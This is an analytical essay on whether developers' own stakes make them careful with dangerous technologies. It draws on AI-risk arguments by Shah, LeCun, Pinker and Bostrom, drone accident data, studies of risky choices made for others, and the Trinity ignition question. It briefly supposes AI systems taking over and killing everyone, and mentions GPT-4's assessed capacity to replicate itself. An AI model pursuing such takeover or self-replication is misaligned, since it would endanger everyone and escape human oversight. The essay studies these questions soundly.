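# How the personal stakes of developers shape risk-taking in dangerous technologies

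## The claim that developers will be careful because they could die too

The personal stakes of a technology's developers are what they stand to gain or lose from it, whether life, health, money, career, reputation or liberty. A rocket engineer may die during a test, a chemist may get rich from a new compound or ruin her lungs with it, and a manager who approves a faulty product may lose his job or go to prison. How these stakes affect risk-taking matters in every hazardous industry. In recent years it has also been disputed in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), because some researchers think a sufficiently capable system could kill everyone, including its developers.

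According to the self-interest argument, developers will make a technology safe enough because its failure would harm, and might kill, them too. A developer here is anyone who decides how to build, test or release the technology, whether an engineer or a chief executive.

Most personal stakes can encourage either caution or haste. Developers can make money by launching early and lose it in a recall. Their wish to stay alive doesn't settle how careful they will be either, though this is easier to miss. A technology can kill its developers, which is a reason to go slowly, but it can also save them from dying of age or illness, which is a reason to hurry, and presumably a stronger one at sixty than at thirty. *People will try to make ASI*, an undated dialogue on a personal website about artificial superintelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities), lists cures for diseases among the benefits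 AI companies promise.

### What its proponents claim

Rohin Shah gave the clearest statement of the argument in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), an interview transcript, when he was a doctoral student in AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley. He guessed there was about a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if those already worried about the long-term future did nothing more to prevent it. He called the number extremely rough. Part of his reason was that the institutions developing AI would be careful, since extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else.

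Shah's interviewers raised the common objection that competition pushes companies to build more powerful systems despite safety failures. Shah replied that nuclear deterrence needs a threat to hurt the other side, whereas with a catastrophe caused by AI, "if the destruction happens, that affects you too". He was a bit worried by a harder case for his view, in which the United States and China both believe that whoever gets there first "just wins the universe". But he expected "significantly less risky behavior" even then, because extinction is still worse than losing, and he did not expect anyone to race ahead without considering safety.

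This claim is more modest than it may sound, because a government that cuts the risk of extinction from 20% to 10% has behaved significantly less riskily but still leaves a 10% chance of extinction.

Shah also relied less on this argument than on his expectation that progress would be gradual. Weaker systems would fail in smaller ways first, and researchers would see the failures and correct their causes. If AI instead went from below human level to vastly above it within a week, he put the chance of doom at 70% or perhaps more, a figure he endorsed even less firmly than his others. Developers would have just as much to lose in that case, but without warning they could do little to act on their wish to survive. Shah now heads AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in December 2025, he still expected to see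 problems coming.

Two better-known sceptics of AI catastrophe make claims that resemble his. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an audience in Paris in June 2023 that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He compared asking how to make human-level AI safe to asking how to make a turbojet safe in 1930, before anyone had invented one. Turbojets eventually became extremely reliable.

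In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), part of which Popular Science ran as *We're told to fear robots*, the psychologist Steven Pinker gave this advice about an all-powerful and malevolent computer: "Don't build one." He argued that the disaster stories refute themselves, because they need humans gifted enough to design an omnipotent AI and "so moronic" that they give it control of the universe without testing it. He made the same point in a letter that the biologist Jerry Coyne posted on his site, Why Evolution Is True, as *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). The letter discusses an imaginary machine that turns all matter, including people, into paperclips. Pinker wrote that nobody would ever build a machine with that single goal, for the same reason that "even my Cuisinart has a safety guard".

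In these passages, LeCun and Pinker both appeal to engineers' competence, not their fear of death. A food processor has a guard even though its designer's fingers are not at risk. The same goes for bridges, which Pinker also cites, borrowing the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that civil engineers do not talk about bridges "that don't fall down" because that is simply what building a bridge means. A competent engineer who would also die in an accident has two reasons to be careful, but either can fail without the other, and competence depends heavily on practice. LeCun says turbojets became safe "eventually", which allows for many engine failures while engineers were learning, but no engineers would be left to learn from a failure that killed everyone.

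Some people outside academia also trust in personal stakes. In August 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his colleagues were glad he had become a father because they thought raising a child would help him make "better decisions for humanity" (Smith, 2025, *Sam Altman says colleagues are glad he's a dad now*). Their hope seems to rest on a stake in someone else's future, which might influence a person who thinks little about his own death.

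### Four steps, and how each can fail

Spelled out, the self-interest argument needs four things to be true:

1. The developer would suffer from a failure of the technology.
2. The developer believes this.
3. The loss outweighs what the developer expects to gain by taking the risk.
4. The developer has the power to act on it.

Suppose a developer would personally lose *L* in a disaster, thinks a precaution would lower the probability of that disaster by *d*, and would have to give up *C* in money, time and standing to take it. A purely self-interested developer takes the precaution when *d* × *L* is greater than *C*. The developer is therefore less likely to take it if the harm falls on strangers, which makes *L* small, or if the rewards for pressing on are large, which makes *C* large. The same is true if the developer sees no danger, or sees one and cannot alter it, because *d* is then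 close to zero.

The first step of the argument, that developers share the danger, holds almost by definition for human extinction but much less well for smaller disasters. An engineer who lives upstream of a dam, for example, does not drown when it breaks. The self-interest argument for AI therefore applies mainly to the most extreme disasters, and anyone who relies on it needs another reason to expect developers to be careful about lesser harms.

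Fear of dying makes developers careful only if they recognize the danger, and they may not. *Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow*, a reply to *Enlightenment Now* on the Effective Altruism Forum, answers the book's advice "don't build one" by pointing out that someone may create the dangerous machine without intending or foreseeing it. The advice helps only a developer who can tell which machine is dangerous. Some inventors could not, or misjudged how near the danger was. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, opens with the self-interest argument as a reader's objection ("If everyone dies, they die too") and answers it partly with such cases. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer who had built a working rocket car, died in 1930 when an experimental engine exploded. Thomas Midgley poisoned himself with the lead that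 he insisted was safe.

These cases show that a personal stake does not guarantee care. They cannot show how often it fails to, because nobody has counted the inventors who were frightened, took precautions and lived. Some of the examples are also weak as anecdotes. The essay includes the statistician Ronald Fisher, a smoker whose work served to cast doubt on the link between cigarettes and lung cancer, but he died of colon cancer, which tobacco may or may not have caused. What happened after Valier's death matters more for the argument. His apprentice went on to develop better safety precautions, so fear or grief did improve the engineering, but too late to save Valier, and this was possible because someone survived him.

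The If Anyone Builds It essay offers the guess that many people who run AI companies accept the case for danger in the abstract but have never pictured their own friends and families dead. This guess is based partly on its authors' conversations with people who later ran such companies. Heads of AI companies have put the risk of catastrophe in double-digit percentages, so open denial cannot fully explain why they continue. But the guess is hard to test from outside, and a person who says "10%" and carries on may fully believe it and think the gamble is worth taking.

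That possibility belongs to the third step, where the developer weighs loss against gain. The gains include pay, fame, interesting work and, for some, a longer life. A few people do not count extinction as a clear loss. The same essay quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), who imagined AI systems taking over and killing everyone and asked, "is it so bad?" The self-interest argument has little force for someone who means that, even though they could die too.

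The fourth step is the one that ordinary employees are most likely to fail. Suppose a researcher values her own life at $10 million and thinks that resigning would lower the chance of catastrophe by one in a million. That reduction is worth $10 to her, and resigning may cost her a salary in six or seven figures. Her chief executive, if he could lower the chance by a full percentage point, has ten thousand times as much reason to act. Yet he may reason in much the same way that if his company stopped, a rival would carry on. Elon Musk said something close to this in June 2025 when he explained why he had stopped dragging his feet on AI. He said it was happening with or without him, so he could be "a spectator or a participant". The If Anyone Builds It essay says such reasoning contains a grain of truth but oversimplifies human psychology. The arithmetic holds even for a kind and truthful researcher,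 as long as she is thinking only about her own survival.

### Costs that fall on other people

A developer may consider more than her own survival. If she doesn't, she leaves out what economists call the external cost, the part of a loss that falls on people other than the one who decides. Car brakes carry this kind of cost. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible fault in the brake calipers that could lengthen stopping distances or cause a loss of control. A buyer who cares about her own safety will pay something for good brakes. But if the brakes she and the manufacturer settle on fail to stop the car in time, a pedestrian's injuries are an external cost, because he had no part in the sale.

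Drivers put pedestrians at risk even though they are in danger themselves. Similarly, if a developer would die along with everyone else, self-interest gives her a reason to avoid only her own death, which is one of about eight billion. She would need to care about other people to count the rest. She can therefore fear her own technology, weigh the danger to herself rationally, and still accept a far higher risk than the public would if asked.

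### The ordinary business reasons for safety

The brake recall example comes from *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), which uses it to explain why companies tend to spend too little on protecting people who are not their customers. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. The paper is about the incentives that any company has to make its products safe, which people often confuse with the developers' personal wish to stay alive.

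They described three sources of such incentives: market forces, liability law, and regulation by industry or government. Market forces work when a company and its customers both know how safe a product is and the customers prefer safety, because customers will then refuse an unsafe product or pay less for it. An unsafe release also damages the company's reputation and may bring lawsuits and burdensome new rules. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for many years therefore has good commercial reasons to take care.

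Each part of that mechanism can fail. Customers may be unable to judge the danger, the company may misjudge it too, and poor corporate governance can lead to bad decisions about risk even when the danger is understood. Liability law and safety regulation exist partly to correct these failures. Askell and her co-authors thought that all these incentives looked weaker for AI than for other industries, partly because customers cannot inspect a complex machine-learning model any better than passengers can inspect aviation software. Companies also have reasons not to be cautious. Testing takes time and money, a safer system may perform less well, and delay may lose the advantages of being first, although Askell and her co-authors noted that latecomers often do better than pioneers. They were describing the incentives in 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT.

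LeCun has relied on this business mechanism as well. In an interview that Gizmodo carried, he described most companies as neither good nor evil, "just maximizing profits", with rules and laws to keep the economy from getting out of control, and he expected the same to hold for AI. His argument does not depend on developers fearing for their own lives. In Paris in 2023, he opposed regulation meant to stall AI development, so he presumably had rules on products in mind.

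The commercial and personal arguments for caution differ most in the worst case, human extinction. Lawsuits, lost customers and damaged reputations all follow the harm, and after extinction there would be no courts or customers. A company may still fear smaller accidents on the way, and a regulator may still act beforehand, but the threat of later punishment cannot deter the final disaster itself. People who expect AI developers to avoid it therefore appeal to the developers' interest in their own survival. Askell and colleagues also allowed for a third motive. They treated companies as pure profit-seekers to analyse a kind of worst case, but said they did not find this picture plausible and warned that treating companies this way can make it come true. Companies consist of people, many of whom care what their products do to others. Of the three motives, only this concern for others leads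 companies to take external costs into account without outside intervention.

### Who decides and who is in danger

Shah said that historical case studies of how people have handled new technologies could change his mind about whether AI researchers would deal with problems as they arose. There are many such cases, but many of them concern operators, the people who run a finished machine, such as pilots, miners and reactor crews. Operators face different risks and choices than developers do. A pilot who makes a bad mistake may die within a minute. He has met most of the hazards of his job before, has heard how colleagues died, and can turn back if a flight looks wrong, but he cannot redesign the wing. The wing's designer makes her choice years before a crash and will probably not be on board.

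Managers set budgets and deadlines and often have the final say on release, in which case they are developers too. Yet they tend to hear of a danger second-hand, from engineers who understand it better but have less authority to stop the work. Within a single company, then, the person who believes in the danger, the person with the power to act on it, and the person the machine would kill may be three different people.

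Evidence about pilots and miners applies only partly to developers. If pilots fly more carefully when their own lives depend on it, that is good evidence that fear of death can change behaviour when the danger is close, familiar and under the person's own control. It is much weaker evidence that such fear will affect an executive choosing a release date for a machine whose worst failure nobody has ever seen.

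## Builders and operators in physical danger from their own technology

A drone pilot does much the same job as a pilot in a cockpit, but if he makes a bad decision, others may get hurt and he will not. Aviation researchers say that he lacks shared fate. Comparing the two kinds of pilot is therefore something close to a natural test of the self-interest argument. Remote pilots crash more often than pilots on board, as we would expect if fear for their own safety makes people careful.

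### Accident rates with and without a pilot on board

*Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, by NASA human-factors researcher Alan Hobbs, compares accident rates for drones and crewed aircraft. In the early 2000s, some types of drone had accidents at 30 to 300 times the rate of general aviation (civil flying outside the scheduled airlines). The US Army reported 49.3 accidents per 100,000 flying hours for its drones and 4.4 for its crewed aircraft, and acknowledged that many drone accidents went unreported. Hobbs thought it more reliable to count only destroyed aircraft, since units are less likely to overlook a wreck or disagree about what counts as one. In 2015, the US Air Force lost 4.0 MQ-9 drones per 100,000 hours, compared with 0.41 crewed aircraft.

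Much of this gap comes from poor equipment and missing information rather than from the pilots' lack of fear. Drones often had uncertified parts and few backup systems. Their pilots could not hear the engine, feel turbulence or smell a fire. One pilot apparently did not know that his aircraft was upside down shortly before it crashed. Another, whose throttle was stuck, did not notice that his aircraft was still climbing until it was 300 feet above the altitude he had commanded. Over a satellite link, a second or more can pass between a pilot's command and the response on his screen. One pilot in a hurry meant to lower the landing gear but shut down the engine, because the two buttons were next to each other. Most of these pilots would probably have made the same mistakes with their own lives at stake.

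The MQ-9's loss rate was significantly lower in 2015 than in earlier years, although its pilots still flew it from the ground. Something other than fear for their own safety must have reduced the losses.

Hobbs warns that quiet, comfortable control rooms make it harder to stay alert, and he cites research that found boredom, low mood and chronic fatigue among the crews of the Predator, an earlier Air Force drone. Pilots on board might fly more safely because physical danger holds their attention, even if remote pilots care just as much about the outcome. If so, better shifts and better-designed control rooms could partly make up for the missing danger.

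Remote pilots also have a good reason to lose more aircraft. A pilot on board tries to save the aircraft because he is in it. When a drone's engine fails, the only people at risk are on the ground or in other aircraft, so the safest course may be to crash it deliberately somewhere empty. Before NASA used a drone called Ikhana to monitor wildfires in 2007, planners picked more than 280 sites for emergency landings or crashes. The Air Force's figures count a deliberate crash against remote pilots even when it was the right decision. A fairer test would compare how often remote and onboard pilots injure other people.

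People can also be in danger without knowing it. One remote pilot told Hobbs and his colleagues that his display showed another aircraft converging with his own. Air traffic control had no information about it. He found it with the drone's camera and moved out of the way. The other pilot was the only one of the two who could have died in a collision, and he remained, in the remote pilot's words, "completely oblivious".

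### Giving remote pilots a sense of danger

Some engineers have tried to artificially restore the shared fate of operator and machine. James Hing and Paul Oh of Drexel University described one attempt in a chapter of the collection that opens with Valavanis, Oh and Piegl's *Guest Editorial for the Special Volume On Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* (2008). Accident reconstruction experts had observed that drone pilots often make needlessly risky manoeuvres. After talking with cognitive psychologists, Hing and Oh adopted the hypothesis that pilots do so because they do not share the aircraft's fate.

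Their remedy was to have the pilot fly the drone from a flight simulator on a motorized platform, which tilts up to 25 degrees forwards, backwards and sideways and can turn a full circle. Sensors in the drone send its rotation speed to the ground, where the platform copies the motion. Since the platform cannot move as far as an aircraft, it gives a brief push in the right direction and then returns to level too slowly for the pilot to notice.

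Hing and Oh planned to test three groups: Predator pilots who had flown crewed aircraft, Predator pilots who had not, and people who fly drones by watching them from the ground. They wanted to know whether a sensation of shared fate would change how much risk the pilots took, and whether cockpit experience would help. Hobbs thought cockpit experience probably gives remote pilots attitudes that contribute to safety, although he called the matter far from settled. If he is right, people may keep habits they learned in danger even when they are no longer at risk.

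However, Hing and Oh published before running the pilot trials. In the engineering tests they reported, which used a model aeroplane, the platform lagged behind its commands, especially when turning, and faulty sensor readings from real flights drove it to the limit of its travel and held it there. The chapter presents a hypothesis and a machine for testing it, but no evidence that any pilot flew more cautiously.

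Robert Joslin of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University later made a much stronger claim in *Remote control*, an article for the magazine *Aerospace*. He wrote that numerous studies had examined remedies such as motion cues, and that remote pilots manoeuvred less aggressively with them, but he named none of the studies. His wording about "risk-taking behaviour" and unnecessary high-risk manoeuvres closely resembles Hing and Oh's, so he may have had their project in mind. Their 2008 chapter does not support his claim, though they had planned further work to measure the system's effects, which could have produced such a result.

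*Motion feedback improves performance in teleoperating UAVs* (2014) describes an experiment in which participants held a simulated aircraft in a hover. The experimenters varied the strength of the motion feedback and measured how well participants flew and how much they moved the control stick. The aim was to make operators more aware of what the aircraft was doing. Better information may improve a person's flying in such a test without making them less willing to take risks.

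Even a perfect version of Hing and Oh's trials would face the same difficulty. They noted that pilots on board fly partly by feel and often ease off the controls when the forces on them become too strong. Those forces may frighten the pilot, but he can also tell from them that he is straining the aircraft. If motion makes a remote pilot gentler, it may have reduced either his ignorance or his indifference, and his flight path would look the same in both cases. He also knows that the motion platform won't kill him. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving half the pilots motion cues and, independently, charging half of them a substantial sum for every crash. If the motion made pilots gentler and the money made no difference, ignorance would be the better explanation.

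Joslin also quoted from the transcripts of US military drone accidents. "Okay, interesting. We are falling out of the sky," said one crew member. Joslin took such remarks as signs of a "somewhat laissez-faire and disconnected attitude". They may be, although pilots on board also learn to sound calm in emergencies. These transcripts come only from flights that crashed, so they leave out remote pilots who worried about the weather and turned back early.

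Hobbs listed the effect of lacking shared fate among the questions researchers had yet to answer. For a master's thesis, Dahl (2018) surveyed people across the aviation industry about how they saw risk, safety and their organization's safety culture, and generally found no difference between those who worked with crewed and uncrewed aircraft. He described the study as limited, and people's answers to a questionnaire may differ from how they act when an engine fails. Yet an article in the trade publication DroneLife (2026) still treats the problem as established, listing the "absence of shared fate" as something that aggravates attention tunnelling, in which an operator fixes on one display and misses everything else.

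Whether a pilot shares the danger matters more when there are passengers. Joslin was writing about proposals for airliners with one pilot on board and a backup pilot on the ground, who would take over in an emergency. If the pilot on board collapsed, everyone in the aircraft would depend on someone who could not be hurt by his own decisions. Joslin allowed one exception to the usual preference for a pilot on board. In the Germanwings disaster, a pilot deliberately crashed an airliner full of people, and staff on the ground could conceivably have prevented it if they had been able to disable his controls. Sharing the danger gives a pilot a reason to protect his passengers only if he wants to live.

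### The people who choose dangerous work

People choose their jobs, which also weakens comparisons between people in danger and people out of it. Yassmin Ebrahim and colleagues at the University of New South Wales gave personality tests to 117 students from the School of Aviation and elsewhere in the university. According to General Aviation News' *Risky business* (2022), the pilots scored higher on thrill and adventure seeking, but the risks they took were "calculated" and they were more cautious when flying.

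If that is right, pilots as a group might look no more careful than anyone else even if danger makes each of them more careful, because they were bolder to begin with. Comparing accident rates would then understate the effect of fear. The same problem presumably applies to people who build experimental rockets. But the evidence is thin, because the subjects were students and because pilots who enjoy risk may like to describe themselves as calculating.

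A University of Aberdeen study gives some indication of which dangers pilots fear. Researchers asked private pilots whether they would take off in various imaginary situations. According to the university's summary, *Pilots downplay impact of stress on flight safety*, they tended to say they would take off if the pilot was under stress or if checklists or sunglasses were missing, but would stay on the ground if the pilot was ill or the aircraft had a faulty airspeed indicator or seatbelt.

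These pilots' own lives were at stake in every scenario. Some of their choices to fly were probably sensible, since flying without sunglasses is rarely fatal. Stress is more serious because it impairs the judgement a pilot needs to notice that he is unfit to fly. It is also less obviously dangerous than a broken instrument. As far as choices on paper can show, the pilots' wish to survive seems to have made them cautious mainly about the hazards they recognized.

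### Choosing for oneself and for other people

Laboratory experiments avoid much of the self-selection problem. An experimenter can ask the same people to make a risky choice first for themselves and then for someone else, or can assign each task to a separate group of volunteers. If personal stakes make people careful, they should take more risks when someone else bears the result.

On average, people's risk preferences do not change when they make decisions for others. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants. It measures the difference with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two group averages in standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely individual scores spread). A positive figure means people took more risk for others than for themselves.

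| Type of decision | Studies | Difference (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 49 | 0.009 | −0.092 to 0.109 |
| Money | 31 | 0.036 | −0.095 to 0.167 |
| Personal relationships | 8 | 0.571 | 0.296 to 0.847 |
| Medical | 11 | −0.297 | −0.481 to −0.112 |

The overall average effect is almost exactly zero, but it combines effects in opposite directions. People took noticeably more risks with a friend's relationships than with their own, but they were more cautious when making medical choices for others. If the scores followed a bell curve, a typical medical choice for another person would be riskier than only about 38% of the medical choices people made for themselves.

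The medical result matters most for dangerous technologies because it is the only one that concerns bodily harm. It goes against the idea that people take more risks with other people's bodies than with their own. Batteux and colleagues suggested that people follow social norms when they choose for others, and that these norms favour caution in medicine. Blame probably matters too. Batteux and colleagues also cited research in which doctors chose more conservatively for patients than for themselves because they feared legal consequences. In an investment experiment by Pollmann, Potters and Trautmann, people took more risk for others than for themselves, but the difference vanished when the experimenters held them accountable. A person who would escape the physical harm may therefore still be careful if he expects to be held responsible for it.

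Expected blame can also distort a decision. *Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk* used two studies to test the prediction that people who fear blame will choose sure gains for others but gamble to avoid sure losses. On this account, a manager who must either announce a costly delay or hope that a faulty part holds might choose to hope. But Batteux and colleagues found that, on average across experiments, people took less risk for others than for themselves when every outcome was a loss (*g* = −0.264).

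That result also counts against the self-interest argument. Psychologists have long known that people who face a certain loss often gamble to escape it. One explanation is that their feelings about the outcome drive the choice, and that those feelings are weaker when the loss is someone else's. If so, a personal stake sometimes makes people more reckless. A developer about to lose her company may take a risk that a calm outsider would refuse, even though she would be hurt if it went wrong.

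The stakes in all of these experiments were far lower than those of a dangerous technology. All but one of the financial studies involved two- or three-digit sums, and the participants who received real money usually got a single-digit amount. The medical choices were hypothetical, so participants could appear responsible without facing any consequences. They also mostly chose for relatives, friends or long-term patients. Batteux and colleagues had only four medical results for strangers, who make up nearly everyone a developer might harm. The estimate for strangers was similar but so uncertain that the true difference could have been zero or even slightly towards more risk.

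The experiments that Batteux and colleagues combined also compared choices that affect only oneself with choices that affect only someone else. The self-interest argument is about the difference between an engineer who rides in her own machine, and so chooses for herself and her passengers together, and one who stays behind and chooses only for the passengers. The experiments did not measure that difference.

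A second review, Polman and Wu's *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020), also describes mixed findings. Some researchers found that people make riskier choices for others than for themselves, some found that they make safer ones, and some found no difference. These results don't support a general claim that people become careless once they are out of danger themselves. Their behavior appears to depend on what is at stake, how they see the choice and who will blame them.

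### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Most of the people in these studies had not built the technology that might hurt them. Builders have an extra problem because they may face a hazard that nobody has encountered before. Max Valier had good reason to want his rocket engine not to explode, as Thomas Midgley did to avoid lead poisoning. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build an atomic bomb, faced a similar problem on a global scale. Some of them wondered whether the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end all life on Earth, including their own.

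The worry had a basis in physics. A nuclear explosion heats the surrounding air enough that nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release more energy. That energy could heat the next layer of air, and so on around the world. But hot air also radiates energy away, and the reaction can spread only if fusion releases energy faster than radiation removes it, so the physicists had to compare the two rates.

Häggström's *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) recounts how Manhattan Project physicists assessed the risk that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The consensus was that it probably would not, but because so much was at stake, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller looked into it more closely. Their report concluded that ignition was very unlikely, though its final sentence cited "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental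 foundations" and called further work highly desirable.

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, writes that the project went ahead with its first test, Trinity, in July 1945 despite this remaining doubt. But the report is from 1946, so the project's leaders cannot have read that sentence before the test. The sentence does suggest that physicists who understood the problem as well as anyone still wanted better evidence a year later, and they presumably had no more of it in 1945.

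The episode gives the self-interest argument mixed support. The physicists took the danger seriously and assigned capable people to study it, which is roughly what Rohin Shah expects of AI developers. It is impossible to say whether they did so from fear, conscience or curiosity. They then went ahead before the knowledge was complete, during a war they badly wanted to end. Nearly all of them thought the danger remote, so their own survival gave them little reason to wait.

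Suppose a physicist at the Trinity test had put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at one in a million. The risk to his own life would have been trivial compared with the ordinary dangers of 1945. But about 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so the expected number of deaths would have been about 2,300. Häggström does the same calculation for a hypothetical AI model and today's eight billion people and gets 8,000. He does not treat the result as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about what to do when a tiny probability is multiplied by a vast loss. A builder who thought only of himself would never face that problem, because he would not count other people's deaths.

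Häggström begins his paper with a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing himself and his three passengers. Häggström uses the story to argue about consent, and points out that the driver at least asks his passengers before risking their lives. The Manhattan Project was secret, so it could not ask the public. The driver also suggests the jump even though he would die too if it failed. He is imaginary, so the story is not evidence of how real drivers behave.

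The atmosphere did not ignite, and physicists now know that it could not have. The calculation reached the right answer, but that does not show that the people who approved the test had enough evidence to do so at the time.

The case is also unusual because a report on it exists. Inquiries seldom follow when a builder takes a precaution and nothing happens, which is partly why nobody has counted the inventors who stayed safe because they were afraid.

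Häggström likens the 1946 report to the technical report that OpenAI published with its GPT-4 model in 2023. OpenAI's report said the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources on its own, and it also called for more research. But the physicists had an easier problem. They could use known laws to compare two quantities, and the air would be the same at the next test. Each new AI model may behave differently from the last, and Häggström says there are no reliable estimates of the probability that releasing one would end in catastrophe. He also warns that risks that seem tolerable individually add up over many releases. If each release carried a 2% risk of catastrophe, humanity would have slightly less than an even chance of surviving 35 of them. This calculation assumes that every release is equally dangerous, but the risk could fall if developers learn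 from each one, or rise if the models become more capable faster than the developers learn.

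## Ageing and illness as reasons to take the gamble sooner

Häggström's figure of 8,000 expected deaths includes only the people a new AI model might kill. Other people die of old age and illness while waiting for a technology that might have saved them. Fear of dying can lead a patient with six months to live to accept an operation that kills one patient in three. The fear that the self-interest argument relies on can therefore also make people take more risks.

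In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) applies this reasoning to AI. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient whose heart disease will otherwise kill him, rather than to Russian roulette, as other writers had. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that everyone now alive will die if nobody builds superintelligence. The paper surprised some readers because Bostrom was well known for warning that AI might cause human extinction, but the idea was not new to him. *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of part of his 2014 book, already includes the argument for speed that advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die within a century.

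### How much risk a longer life is worth

Suppose a woman expects to live another *L* years without superintelligence. If someone launches it successfully, she will live another *M* years, and if the launch fails, she will die at once. When the probability of failure is *x*, a launch gives her (1 − *x*) × *M* years on average, which is more than *L* as long as *x* is below 1 − *L*/*M*. That limit is her break-even risk, the probability of failure at which her life expectancy is the same with or without a launch.

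Bostrom states the rule in terms of the mortality hazard, the chance of dying from ordinary causes in a given year. If the hazard stays constant, a person's average remaining life is one divided by the hazard, so someone with a one-in-forty chance of dying each year can expect to live 40 years. Let *m*₀ be the hazard before superintelligence and *m*₁ the hazard after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Refusing is then worth *q*₀/*m*₀ quality-adjusted years, and launching is worth (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁. Launching is better if

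*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40, because global life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median person is a little over 30. He sets *m*₁ at 1/1,400, because healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If that chance never rose, they would live about 1,400 years on average. If the quality of life stays the same, the break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence only lengthened the average remaining life from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It would rise to 67% if those years were also twice as good.

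The rule depends only on how good the new life would be relative to the old one. Someone who expects it to be 35 times as good breaks even at a 97% risk of death, and someone who expects it to be twice as good breaks even at 50%. A contented person who expects an improvement of only a tenth breaks even at 9%.

Bostrom's figures are averages for everyone alive, but anyone can use their own life expectancy in the rule instead. In a rich country, a person of about 30 can expect to live roughly 50 more years, and a person in their mid-eighties roughly six.

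| Years left without superintelligence | Break-even risk if success adds 20 years | Break-even risk if success brings 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29% | 96.4% |
| 40 | 33% | 97.1% |
| 20 | 50% | 98.6% |
| 6 | 77% | 99.6% |

For a gain of 20 years of life, the older person can accept more than twice as much risk as the younger one, but for a gain of 1,400 years, age makes almost no difference, because even 50 years is little to lose by comparison. Old and young developers would therefore disagree most if they expected modest medical benefits. The oldest might be too frail to gain the full 20 years, though, which would lower their break-even risk.

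Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. If policymakers gave extra weight to the worst off, as some ethical theories require, the best date would probably move earlier. His conclusion suggests that, money and fame aside, a rich and healthy executive in his forties has less reason to hurry than most people, since he already has a good life and can expect decades more of it.

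### Waiting for a safer launch

In practice, a developer can wait while researchers make the system safer, an option left out of the cases so far, which only allowed launching immediately or never. A model Binder published in 2021, which Bostrom cites as a forerunner of his own, shows the trade-off between launching sooner and launching more safely in its simplest form.

Let δ be the yearly chance of dying from something other than the launch. Let *r* be the chance that a launch would be fatal, which falls at a proportional rate of ρ a year as safety research advances. The probability of surviving both a wait of *t* years and the launch itself is

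e^(−δ*t*) × (1 − *r*).

Waiting slightly longer reduces this probability at a proportional rate of δ, because the person may die in the meantime. It also raises it at a rate of ρ*r*/(1 − *r*), because the launch becomes safer. The two rates are equal when the launch risk is

*r** = δ/(δ + ρ).

Above that threshold it is better to wait, and below it further delay is more dangerous than launching.

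Suppose the launch risk falls by about 10% a year, so ρ is 0.10. If δ is 0.001, a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity, the threshold is about 1%. If δ is 0.01, roughly the yearly chance of dying for a sixty-year-old in a rich country, the threshold is about 9%. A developer that age who cared only about his own survival would therefore launch at about nine times the risk that would be best for humanity's survival, even though a failed launch would kill him too. A selfish developer always has more reason to hurry than one concerned with humanity's survival, because he can die of other causes while humanity lives on.

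Binder concluded that safety research can lead a selfish developer to launch sooner, while the risk is still higher than humanity should accept. If a published technique cuts the risk of a launch from 12% to 8%, the selfish sixty-year-old, who would have waited at 12%, launches now, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk was 1%. In this simple model the technique does no net harm, because he would otherwise have launched about three years later at 9%. It could do harm if a treaty or a change of leadership would have stopped him during those three years.

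Bostrom's own timing model has the same structure, but it counts expected years of life instead of the chance of survival. It assumes that the average person has a 2.5% chance of dying each year. If safety research cuts the risk that a launch kills everyone by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to about 19%. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* put the best delay at about eight months if the initial risk is 20%, 9.4 years if it is 50%, and 13.8 years if it is 80%.

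An earlier launch makes more sense when safety research progresses very slowly, because people who wait grow older while the risk barely falls. Very fast progress also favours an earlier launch, because researchers soon remove most of the danger. The longest waits come when progress is moderate, especially if the initial risk is high.

These waiting times fit a young developer poorly. Bostrom assumes a constant yearly risk of death, but people seldom die in their thirties and often die in their eighties. At 2.5% a year, a person has about a 12% chance of dying within five years, while the true figure for a healthy thirty-five-year-old in a rich country is closer to 1%. If we put a yearly risk of 0.2% into Binder's formula, the threshold falls to about 2%. By this formula, a selfish young developer has good reason to wait while safety research keeps making progress. Bostrom agrees that young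 and healthy people can wait longer, though his tables describe the average person.

### How people value distant and additional years

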